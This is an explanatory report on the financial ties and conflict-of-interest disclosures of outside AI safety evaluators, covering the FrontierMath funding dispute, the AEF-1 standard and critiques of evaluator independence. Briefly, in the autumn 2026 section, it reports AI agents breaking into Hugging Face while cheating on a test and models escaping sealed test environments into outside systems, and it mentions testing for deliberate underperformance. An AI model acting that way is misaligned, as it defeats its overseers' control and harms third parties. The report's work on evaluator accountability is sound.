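# Public Disclosure of the Financial Interests and Affiliations of AI Safety Evaluators

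## Who evaluates AI models and which ties matter

An AI safety evaluator is an outside person or organisation that tests an AI developer's models or assesses its safety practices. Developers here are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that build the most capable AI models. Evaluators often have ties to the companies they examine. Some used to work there or still own shares, and others rely on the companies for pay, computing power or early access to models. A tie is a conflict of interest if it could bias the evaluator's judgement, or if a reasonable outsider would suspect that it could.

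Disclosure is usually the first response to such ties. An evaluator might add a note to a test report, or an authority might keep a standing, searchable public register of evaluators and their declared ties. Medicine, company audit and public office have had disclosure rules for years. AI evaluation has no common rules on how evaluators and developers should work together, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), though several organisations have adopted a voluntary standard that includes questions about conflicts of interest.

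### What outside evaluators do

In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. A developer that learns its model is very good at hacking might make it refuse certain requests from the general public, and one that finds bad behaviour might postpone the release.

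Evaluators can also review evidence that others produced. Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, complains that people who write about AI auditing don't distinguish producing evidence from reviewing it, although the two probably take different skills. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), another American nonprofit, does both. It measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and it has reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. OpenAI described a similar mix in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. It let some outside assessors read a model's reasoning traces, under security controls, to look for signs of deliberate underperformance, and it asks others to comment on its methods.

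A tie to the developer matters more in a review than in a capability test. A capability test produces a score, and once the model is public, another laboratory can at least try a similar test. A review often ends in a judgement based on private documents. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without intending an insult, for a conclusion that depends on facts the reviewer leaves out of the report. Readers then have little to go on except the reviewer's competence and honesty.

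### Nonprofits, firms, universities and governments

Most of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits. Besides METR and Redwood they include Transluce and SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology. Philanthropists pay for much of this work. The staff often come from the industry: METR's founder had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she set it up in 2022, as Business Standard recounted in *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

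Commercial evaluators charge for their work. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, for its first evaluation from inside the company, and pays for that work directly. Firms that already audit cybersecurity and privacy controls, such as Schellman, now sell assessments of AI systems.

University researchers seldom take fees from developers for testing, but they need computing power. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. Academics depend on corporate partnerships to use it, and Hatheway argues that this shapes which questions they ask.

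Governments also have their own evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both are publicly funded, which removes the most obvious tie, but the American centre tests models under voluntary agreements, so it needs the developers' consent.

Being outside the company does not by itself make an evaluator independent in any of these arrangements. The Congressional Research Service made the same point about evaluators of government programmes in *Independent Evaluators of Federal Programs*.

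### Why independence became a public question in autumn 2026

*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (CNBC, 2026) says evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until that summer. Then OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and got into the systems of outside organisations. METR investigated the first incident with Redwood and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, also took on the second. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon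 backed the idea.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outsider check it again, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The outsider is to be "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

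The accord leaves nearly everything else about the outside auditor open. It creates no legal duty and no penalty, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, and the signatories neither named auditors nor agreed on what an auditor must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this looseness, arguing that developers can choose their own auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks the promise because it was made in public. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without a definition of independence or a rule on conflicts of interest, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, as a note at the head of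 her article discloses.

The White House later added dates, announcing in December that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That wording does not include the word "independent", though this may be shorthand. Hiring also implies a fee, and payment by the company under review is among the ties that critics worry about most.

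### The kinds of tie

Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models, according to one estimate reported by NPR. A founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers. Ties are therefore normal in this field and do not prove bias. The list below gives the main kinds, each with an invented example.

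| Tie | Plain example | Whose tie it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Shares kept from a former job | A tester left a developer last year and still owns its shares | Individual |
| Payment by the developer | A developer pays a consulting firm to examine its safety controls | Organisation |
| Donations from the developer's employees | An engineer at a developer gives money to a nonprofit that tests its models | Organisation |
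| Free computing credits | A nonprofit runs thousands of tests on a developer's model and gets no bill | Organisation |
| A spouse's job | A tester's husband works in the developer's sales team | Individual |
| A pending job offer | A reviewer is finishing a report on a company that has just offered her a post | Individual |
| Investment by a rival | A developer buys a stake in a firm that tests a competitor's models | Organisation |
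| Dependence on future access | A nonprofit can do its work only if the developer shows it the next model early | Organisation |

Evaluators who own shares in an AI developer cannot always sell them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can cash out their equity. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may therefore still hold a large interest in it.

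The influence of a possible future job is harder to determine. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. Given that gap, an evaluator might think about a job at a developer long before receiving an offer. A rule that covers only pending offers would miss any influence before then.

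Free computing power and model access can make evaluators dependent on AI companies even when no money changes hands. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has acknowledged in one of its reports that working with nonpublic models and not having to pay for all the computing power it uses give it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A donor could pay for computing credits instead, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) quotes one interviewee as saying, "You have to stay on their good side." Evaluators who cannot secure more time for testing are also in a weak position to dispute findings. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model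 before its release.

An evaluator has a reason to be harsh on a developer if one of the developer's competitors has invested in the evaluator, or if the evaluator owns shares in a competitor. A financial stake in one developer therefore matters when the evaluator tests any of the others, although people who worry about conflicts of interest mostly have leniency in mind.

### Organisations and individuals

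If a tester owns shares in a developer, her employer can assign someone else to the project. That remedy fails when the organisation itself depends on the developer, because everyone who works there shares the tie, even those with no personal financial stake in it. Organisations vary in how much they depend on developers. Buck says that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. The same loss would probably threaten an organisation set up mainly to test unreleased models.

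METR has disclosed both organisational and individual ties. Its staff work in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some developers' employees. Some people on the project covered by the disclosure also had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies.

Evaluators can also have indirect ties through the people who fund their funders. In September 2026 a Substack author, Kevin Bass, claimed in a post with nearly 5 million views that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose charitable holdings include Anthropic shares. Protos covered the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* but did not verify it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that Bass had placed in the chain, wrote that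 the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Outsiders could not settle the dispute from public records. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures Foundation, another link in the supposed chain, names hundreds of public stocks but lists private investments under generic headings, so readers cannot tell whether they include Anthropic. METR's statement that it takes no money from developers can be accurate whether or not such indirect ties exist.

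### Declaring, publishing, recusing and divesting

Arguments about conflicts of interest tend to confuse four different acts. Suppose a tester used to work for a developer, still owns some of its shares, and now works for a nonprofit that is about to examine the developer's new model. She *declares* the tie when she tells her employer or some authority what she owns. Someone *publishes* it by making it available to the public, in a report or a register. She *recuses* herself when she stands aside from this evaluation. She *divests* when she sells the shares or gives them away.

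Any of these can happen without the others. Her employer might file the declaration and show it to nobody, or quietly move her to another project. She might mention the shares in a footnote and go on testing. METR did something similar when it published the personal relationships of people who worked on the project, though it has since set up a policy for weighing "required skills and potential bias". A tie can also be public without anyone having declared it as a conflict. Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025. NPR noted that their press releases about the evaluation partnership, announced the following September, did not address the potential conflict.

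Organisations have equivalents for all four. A firm recuses itself by turning down the contract and divests by giving up the money or the other business. Reform proposals differ mainly in which of these acts they require. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins and to document how they manage conflicts. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators went further and said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Koivula and Tlaie would instead remove the direct payment by having developers pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors.

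An evaluator cannot divest from some ties, such as a past job or a marriage. Recusal is then the strongest remedy left, but the field is so small that recusal may exclude the only person who knows how to run the test.

### Trust, privacy, retaliation and security

People who agree that evaluators should declare all their interests and affiliations can still disagree about how much the public should see. The main argument for publishing a lot is public trust. Developers choose their own evaluators, and outsiders cannot repeat tests on an unreleased model, so they need another way to judge how far to believe the results. But if readers take every tie as proof of bias, publication can damage trust that an evaluator deserves.

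A full declaration may cover an evaluator's savings and debts, and the employer of a spouse who never agreed to disclosure. METR's wording about "close personal relationships" shows one way to protect privacy, since readers learn that the ties exist but not who has them. This is a form of partial disclosure, in which part of a declaration is made public and the rest is withheld, published later or described only in general terms. However, readers cannot tell from this wording whether the person with the tie was the lead author or an occasional adviser.

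Retaliation is harm, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of access, that someone suffers because of a finding, a disclosure or a funding link. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and CNBC did not establish which side was right. Although the dispute was about contacts rather than money, a register that named an evaluator's friends inside a developer would expose this kind of contact. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

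In October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Enforcing that requires somebody to know about the evaluator's other work, so security is a reason to require full declarations. It may also be a reason to keep parts of them from the public, because a list of people with access to a developer's systems, including their debts and family connections, would help anyone planning to steal from the developer.

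## FrontierMath and the ties that evaluation reports leave out

A contract can also stop an evaluator from disclosing a tie. In 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, built a mathematics test called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. Epoch had agreed not to name OpenAI publicly without permission, and the public learned of the funding only on the day OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than danger, but a developer could commission a safety test on the same terms.

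### How the funding became public

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems, and more than 60 mathematicians helped create the benchmark.

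Epoch announced FrontierMath on 7 November 2024, in a paper that did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and reported that it had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems. The previous best was 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A few hours before the presentation, Epoch had posted a revised paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The acknowledgement did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions, which mattered more for interpreting the score.

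OpenAI's access became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained pseudonymously on LessWrong that Epoch should have disclosed the funding. TechCrunch covered the dispute on 19 January in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Epoch's associate director and co-founder conceded that Epoch had "made a mistake". He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors sooner.

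In its fuller account, Epoch puts less of the blame on the contract. It needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before OpenAI presented o3, so the November paper did not mention OpenAI. The agreement did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch told some of them, without naming the company, but many others did not know.

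The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements too, though these covered only the problems. Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editing tools, because problems that leak online can end up in a model's training data. Most contributors believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it, according to the LessWrong post, and the precautions probably encouraged that belief.

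### Harm from the tie and harm from the delay

Some of the harm came from the tie itself, so Epoch could not have prevented it by disclosing the funding on the first day. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems and its competitors did not, since Epoch could not share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. A developer with the solutions could train a model on them. Less obviously, it could run many experimental models on the problems during development and keep whichever changes raise the score. Either would make the final score a poor guide to how well the model handles new problems.

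There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems for training, and an OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1 "at all". Some critics told Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician replied that a written promise wouldn't be much more reassuring, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

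One can also exaggerate what OpenAI gained. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself and lost only a little time. The commenter adds that Epoch might not have been able to afford the testing on its own. Getting the best performance out of a model on a different benchmark had cost OpenAI around $400,000, which the commenter equates to two or three researchers' salaries at Epoch.

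Epoch's remedy for this harm was technical. It set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so that Epoch could test any developer's models on problems whose solutions no developer had seen. Epoch was still finishing that set when it published its account, well after OpenAI had announced the score. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at the time that he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

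The delay did a different kind of harm, mostly to the contributors. Some of them might have declined to help a developer improve its models, or asked for more money, but they never got the chance to decide. The delay also hurt readers, who for six weeks had good reason to think FrontierMath was a private test under Epoch's sole control, and who then had only a vague line of thanks to warn them when they read OpenAI's score. Some people on LessWrong objected to OpenAI's access itself, but one commenter didn't mind Epoch taking the money, or even OpenAI having the solutions, and objected only to Epoch hiding the arrangement. If Epoch had been open from the start, it would have faced questions about the score but not about its own honesty.

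Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly and proactively. Its tie to OpenAI continued when OpenAI commissioned a further set of harder problems. Epoch AI's *Support Us* repeats the commitment to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It also states that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. Both statements are voluntary, and a reader has to know to look for them on Epoch's website.

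### Who pays for the tests in system cards

The FrontierMath arrangement came out in full only because a contractor complained. Researchers who want a broader picture of who pays for evaluations have to start from what developers and evaluators choose to publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran on it before release. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public cards and traces each one to the organisation that carried it out and then to that organisation's funders.

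Developers had done 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations in the resulting map themselves. Outside evaluators had done the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and developers fund some of the evaluators that help assess their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which relies partly on its authors' own experience, also reports only a few specialised private evaluators, such as Apollo Research, and a few government agencies.

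The ICML paper also examined whether a few funders dominate. Funding would be somewhat uneven even if chance decided who funded whom, so the paper compared the actual concentration with what chance would produce and found it significantly higher. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurs throughout the map. This doesn't show that any funder influenced a result, since a new field that interests only a handful of donors would look much the same without any interference. It does mean that one funder's interests could bear on many evaluations at once, including ones that readers take to be independent of each other.

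The map includes only the evaluations that developers cited in their system cards, and much outside work appears elsewhere. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) examined 186 developer reports and 183 other sources of evaluations. They found that third parties covered bias, harmful content and performance disparities more broadly than developers did. A survey of system cards alone would miss some of that work and the people who paid for it.

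The map shows only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, as the paper acknowledges, and this other blind spot is more serious for anyone designing a register. If a researcher had used the same method on FrontierMath in early December 2024, OpenAI would not have appeared among its funders. The 2026 map could contain similar gaps, and neither its authors nor its readers can tell how many.

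### How often reports omit conflicts of interest

An evaluator's own report is the obvious place to mention a tie. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Each report was scored on nine kinds of background information, with 0 for nothing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The scores measure openness, not the quality of the work, so a report that disclosed that it had no outside review and explained why could earn full marks for its account of review.

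Of the nine categories, reports scored lowest on "integrity", which covers how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest and their contracts. They averaged 0.15 out of 2 on integrity, compared with 1.25 on what was tested.

| Information | Reports that gave it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access and resources available to evaluators | 7 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
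| Selection, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports therefore disclosed nothing about conflicts of interest. The number may be higher, because the study groups conflicts with selection and contracts, and the other three reports, all from developers, mostly described the terms for people in a human comparison group, not for the evaluators. The sample's seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero. Readers already know that a developer has an interest in its own model, but they can't easily guess an outside evaluator's ties.

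Some of those seven evaluators may have had no ties to report, but without a statement, a reader cannot tell whether they had none or left them out. The sample is also small, the scoring is coarse, and the newest report dates from early 2025, before many current practices existed.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts but could use only eight of the interviews. One interviewee, who develops evaluations at an AI company, attributed the gaps to lack of time and to a belief that the technical details are enough to show whether the work is good. Others said that people mostly judge evaluators by reputation. That can work among a few dozen organisations whose members know each other, but it is of little use to a legislator or a journalist.

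Rules and policies did little to fill the gap. Of the 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for or provided disclosure about integrity. Among the six sets of government rules, only the European Union's did so. Even there, the draft code of practice of March 2025 seemed to require that evaluators be checked for conflicts of interest, but not that developers include the result in their report on the model.

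More recent guidance goes further. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes a minimum for evaluators that includes signalling potential conflicts of interest, and AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, has questions about such conflicts. Both are voluntary. The checklist in *Audit Cards* is unusual in covering contracts as well as money, with a question on whether evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements or accepted other contractual limits. That question would have revealed the FrontierMath arrangement, provided Epoch was free to answer it.

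### Confidentiality clauses and a register

Suppose a public register had existed in November 2024 with a field for each benchmark's funder. Epoch could have named OpenAI and broken its contract, left the field blank, or stayed off the register. A register that allowed blanks or was easy to avoid would have omitted OpenAI's funding, the tie that readers most needed to know about.

A law could make confidentiality clauses unenforceable where they conflict with a required declaration. A voluntary register cannot cancel a contract, but it can refuse to list an evaluator that has agreed to hide a funder. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers control the terms on which outsiders evaluate their models, including what they may report. An evaluator that alone insists on disclosure could lose the work to a less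 scrupulous one. Either rule would strengthen an evaluator's negotiating position, and if the rule binds every evaluator, each can tell the developer that disclosure is not negotiable.

A weaker rule would let the evaluator withhold a funder's name but require it to state that a hidden funder exists. One LessWrong commenter suggested something like this, in which Epoch could answer "can't reply" when asked whether it had undisclosed funders. This would have helped the mathematicians, who would have known to ask more before they signed up. It would have helped readers less, because OpenAI's access to the solutions cast doubt only on OpenAI's score. A reader who knew only that "an AI company" had paid could not have told which results to treat with caution.

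The rule would also need a deadline. OpenAI eventually allowed Epoch to name it, but chose the timing, so the public did not find out until the day of the o3 announcement. Contributors need the information before they start work, and readers need it when the benchmark is published.

An override of confidentiality clauses can cover only the funder's identity, who owns the test and who can see the answers, and leave other information confidential. Epoch had good reason to keep its problems secret, and ISED Canada says evaluators may need to withhold information such as test sets that could leak into training data. A developer might also not want competitors to learn which abilities it is testing for or what it pays. Such an override would not affect clauses that restrict what evaluators may publish about their findings, which are a problem particularly with embedded evaluators.

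## The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and what evaluators publish

If many evaluators adopted the same disclosure rules, a developer would find it harder to replace one that refused to hide its funding. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is the closest the field has come to such a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, released it with a checklist in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. SecureBio, another member, says it helped develop the standard and has adopted it, so evaluators have written the rules they promise to follow.

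Three clauses of AEF-1, 2.2 to 2.4, deal with conflicts of interest. Much of the standard concerns other matters, and SecureBio's account of how it applies AEF-1 also covers access to models, control over the analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information.

### Control, policy and disclosure

Clause 2.2 requires that the evaluator be able to state truthfully that "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The "system provider" is the developer whose model the evaluator is testing. The wording appears in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), a critical blog post by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. A developer that owned the evaluator or chose its board would presumably break this clause. One that paid an ordinary fee or supplied free computing credits probably would not, even if the evaluator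 depended heavily on them.

Clause 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict of interest policy that covers their independent evaluations, according to the *Independence and Transparency Policy* that Transluce wrote to meet the clause. Evaluators' policies differ widely in what they allow.

Under clause 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist breaks this into specific questions, and evaluators can publish their answers with their reports. Under item 2.4(3), the evaluator is to disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. Item 2.4(5) covers whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

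These clauses forbid outright only control by the assessed developer. An evaluator may keep most other ties if it discloses them, so what it publishes depends heavily on how it reads 2.4. The general sentence covers almost anything that might bias someone, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant. The checklist questions are narrower and leave less to judgement, but an evaluator could answer them all truthfully and still omit a tie that most readers would want to know about.

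### Payment, gifts and shares

Evaluators disagree most about whether developers should pay them. Apollo Research, which tests whether models might secretly work against their developers, generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this by comparison with larger, well-established industries, where assessors expect to earn a living from their work. METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs and takes nothing for other engagements. Transluce allows itself to sell evaluations but had not done a paid one by November 2026.

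Apollo charges fees for its evaluations but takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Readers can therefore assume that any money a developer paid Apollo was for a particular job. But relying on fees means that Apollo needs further contracts. Apollo and SecureBio both refuse pay that depends on the result, but a developer can still influence an evaluator that hopes to be hired again.

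METR avoids that problem by relying on donations. According to Protos, it announced $71 million of new commitments over about six months in 2026. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, and it presumably lets METR do without fees more easily than a smaller evaluator could. The total does not show who the donors are or how they made their money. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also give METR free computing in the form of tokens, the units of text for which developers normally charge their customers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

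The table compares the four organisations' published positions. An evaluator may still have a rule on a topic its policy doesn't cover, since some keep more detailed policies elsewhere.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research | SecureBio | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by developers | Allowed, but no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Generally asks for a fair market price | Asks some firms to cover costs | None for risk assessments |
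| Donations from developers' employees | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue | No rule in its published norms | No rule in its assessment principles | Says it takes no payment from them |
| Staff with shares or other financial interests | Must stand aside if the interest is significant | Must stand aside | No rule in its assessment principles | Weighs how an outsider would see the conflict |
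| Disclosure of ties | Annual revenue shares, plus relevant ties with each set of findings | Some details of an internal policy | Funding or its absence, and other conflicts, in public reports | Organisational and staff ties in individual reports |

Transluce and Apollo have different rules on shares. Transluce bars anyone with a "significant financial interest" in a developer from evaluating its systems, and includes interests held through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant. It does not define "significant", so a reader can't tell whether $20,000 of shares would count. Apollo's rule has no such threshold and covers anyone "considered to have a financial interest", which leaves the decision to whoever applies the rule. Apollo does not mention relatives.

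Transluce also has a rule that the organisation itself holds no equity in AI developers or any other asset directly tied to their value.

Evaluators also differ in how they publish. SecureBio lets developers review a report before publication and flag confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it makes the model look bad. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Apollo decides case by case how widely to share its work and starts each new project at the most restricted level, because some findings could help people do harm. Both practices can be sensible for dangerous research, but they don't justify withholding who paid for the work. SecureBio promises to include that information in every public report.

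### What Transluce's percentages tell a reader

Transluce publishes the most detailed figures of the four. In 2025 it received 6 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees. It describes all of this money as unrestricted philanthropic donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers as organisations.

If Transluce had disclosed only that no developer gave it money, the statement would have been accurate but rather misleading. Readers would probably not guess that people who worked for two developers supplied 38 per cent of its revenue.

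An employee's gift is still different from the company's. An engineer might give money to an outside tester because she thinks her employer needs tougher testing, and an unrestricted gift doesn't let her choose the tests. But employees can stop giving, and losing 32 per cent of its revenue would hurt almost any nonprofit. Many employees of AI developers also own shares that a damaging report could make less valuable. Even without a bargain, Transluce might find it uncomfortable to upset Anthropic's staff.

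In November 2026 OpenAI chose Transluce as one of four organisations to assess it from the inside, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In the previous year, employees of OpenAI's rival Anthropic had given Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI's own employees had. This difference gives readers most reason to check for leniency in Transluce's work on Anthropic and for a rival's influence in its work on OpenAI, though it doesn't show that either concern is justified. Transluce's policy helps by requiring it to disclose, with its findings, any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or the employees of either.

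The percentages are also given without a total, so readers cannot work out the sums involved. Nor do they show the number of donors, which matters because a single donor giving 32 per cent could threaten the organisation's budget by withdrawing, whereas fifty donors giving that share between them would have to act together.

Transluce also counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave the money. An engineer who leaves Anthropic in June, sells some shares and donates in July is not counted, nor is an outside investor who has never worked there. The other 62 per cent of revenue could therefore include money from people who would gain if a developer did well, so the 38 per cent is best read as a minimum.

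### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026) attacks the Forum's claim to independence as a whole. He mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities support evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. The head of one member organisation, for example, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run an AI programme at a philanthropic organisation. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and the inspectors were paid for by a charity with a similar position in the oil industry.

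The comparison shows why an outsider might be suspicious, but it doesn't show that the suspicion is correct. The post gives no example of an evaluation that came out differently because of these links. Bak-Coleman would probably accept this, since he says he is concerned about the structure and whether the public can trust it, as well as actual influence. He expects people to reply that particular donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs, but he thinks such replies don't address the structure.

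Some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. His second post, in December, discusses the standard and begins with an invented case. A man leaves the AI company he co-founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. Their father has invested in the company. While the man is evaluating it, his sister offers him a job, and he worries that a critical report would lose him both the job and future evaluations. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

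That may be true of the checklist, but the general sentence in 2.4 would still apply. A job offer from one's sister would be hard to exclude under any honest reading of "potential conflicts of interest." The strongest form of the criticism is that an evaluator could omit some conflicts and still appear to have completed the form.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while a widely used policy for medical journals is about one, and that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI. The first complaint is a little unfair, because most of the subjects AEF-1 covers don't belong in a conflict of interest policy. The second is more serious, because other fields have already worked out how to ask about many of these ties, and their rules close most of the gaps described below.

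#### Past jobs

AEF-1's job question, 2.4(5), uses the word "simultaneously", so it excludes past jobs, even one that ended last month. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is an economist who left OpenAI for METR. METR credited the economist for work on evaluations and infrastructure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Bak-Coleman, that report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the economist's former job. METR had publicly announced the hire and named OpenAI as his most recent employer in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), but a reader of the risk report would have had to know about that other document to find this information.

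His other example is a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report on how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. Consulting can be easier to overlook than a former salaried job because it may never appear in a hiring announcement.

Four years is a long time in AI, so a four-year rule like *PNAS*'s would probably apply to a large share of the people who know how to test advanced models. Automatic recusal for all of them would be impractical. Disclosure would be much less of a burden, and former employees who still own shares may have to recuse themselves anyway under policies like Transluce's or Apollo's.

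#### Job talks

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the clearest test of the checklist. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and was published as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman, linking to the disclosures in METR's report, writes that METR disclosed the talks but answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

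METR's answer was correct, because the evaluator did not work for Anthropic and the checklist had no question about talks. Someone who read only the checklist would have concluded that nobody on the team had an employment tie to the company. Bak-Coleman is right to treat this as a gap in the form.

The case is much less damaging to METR than his heading, about "chatting up" a company for a job while evaluating it, might suggest. He could write about the talks because METR had disclosed them. METR's disclosure fits the general sentence in 2.4 better than the narrower question. It shows that an evaluator can follow the standard conscientiously despite its checklist. However, another evaluator could answer "No" to the narrower question and disclose nothing more. Doing so would arguably break 2.4, but outsiders would have no way to find out.

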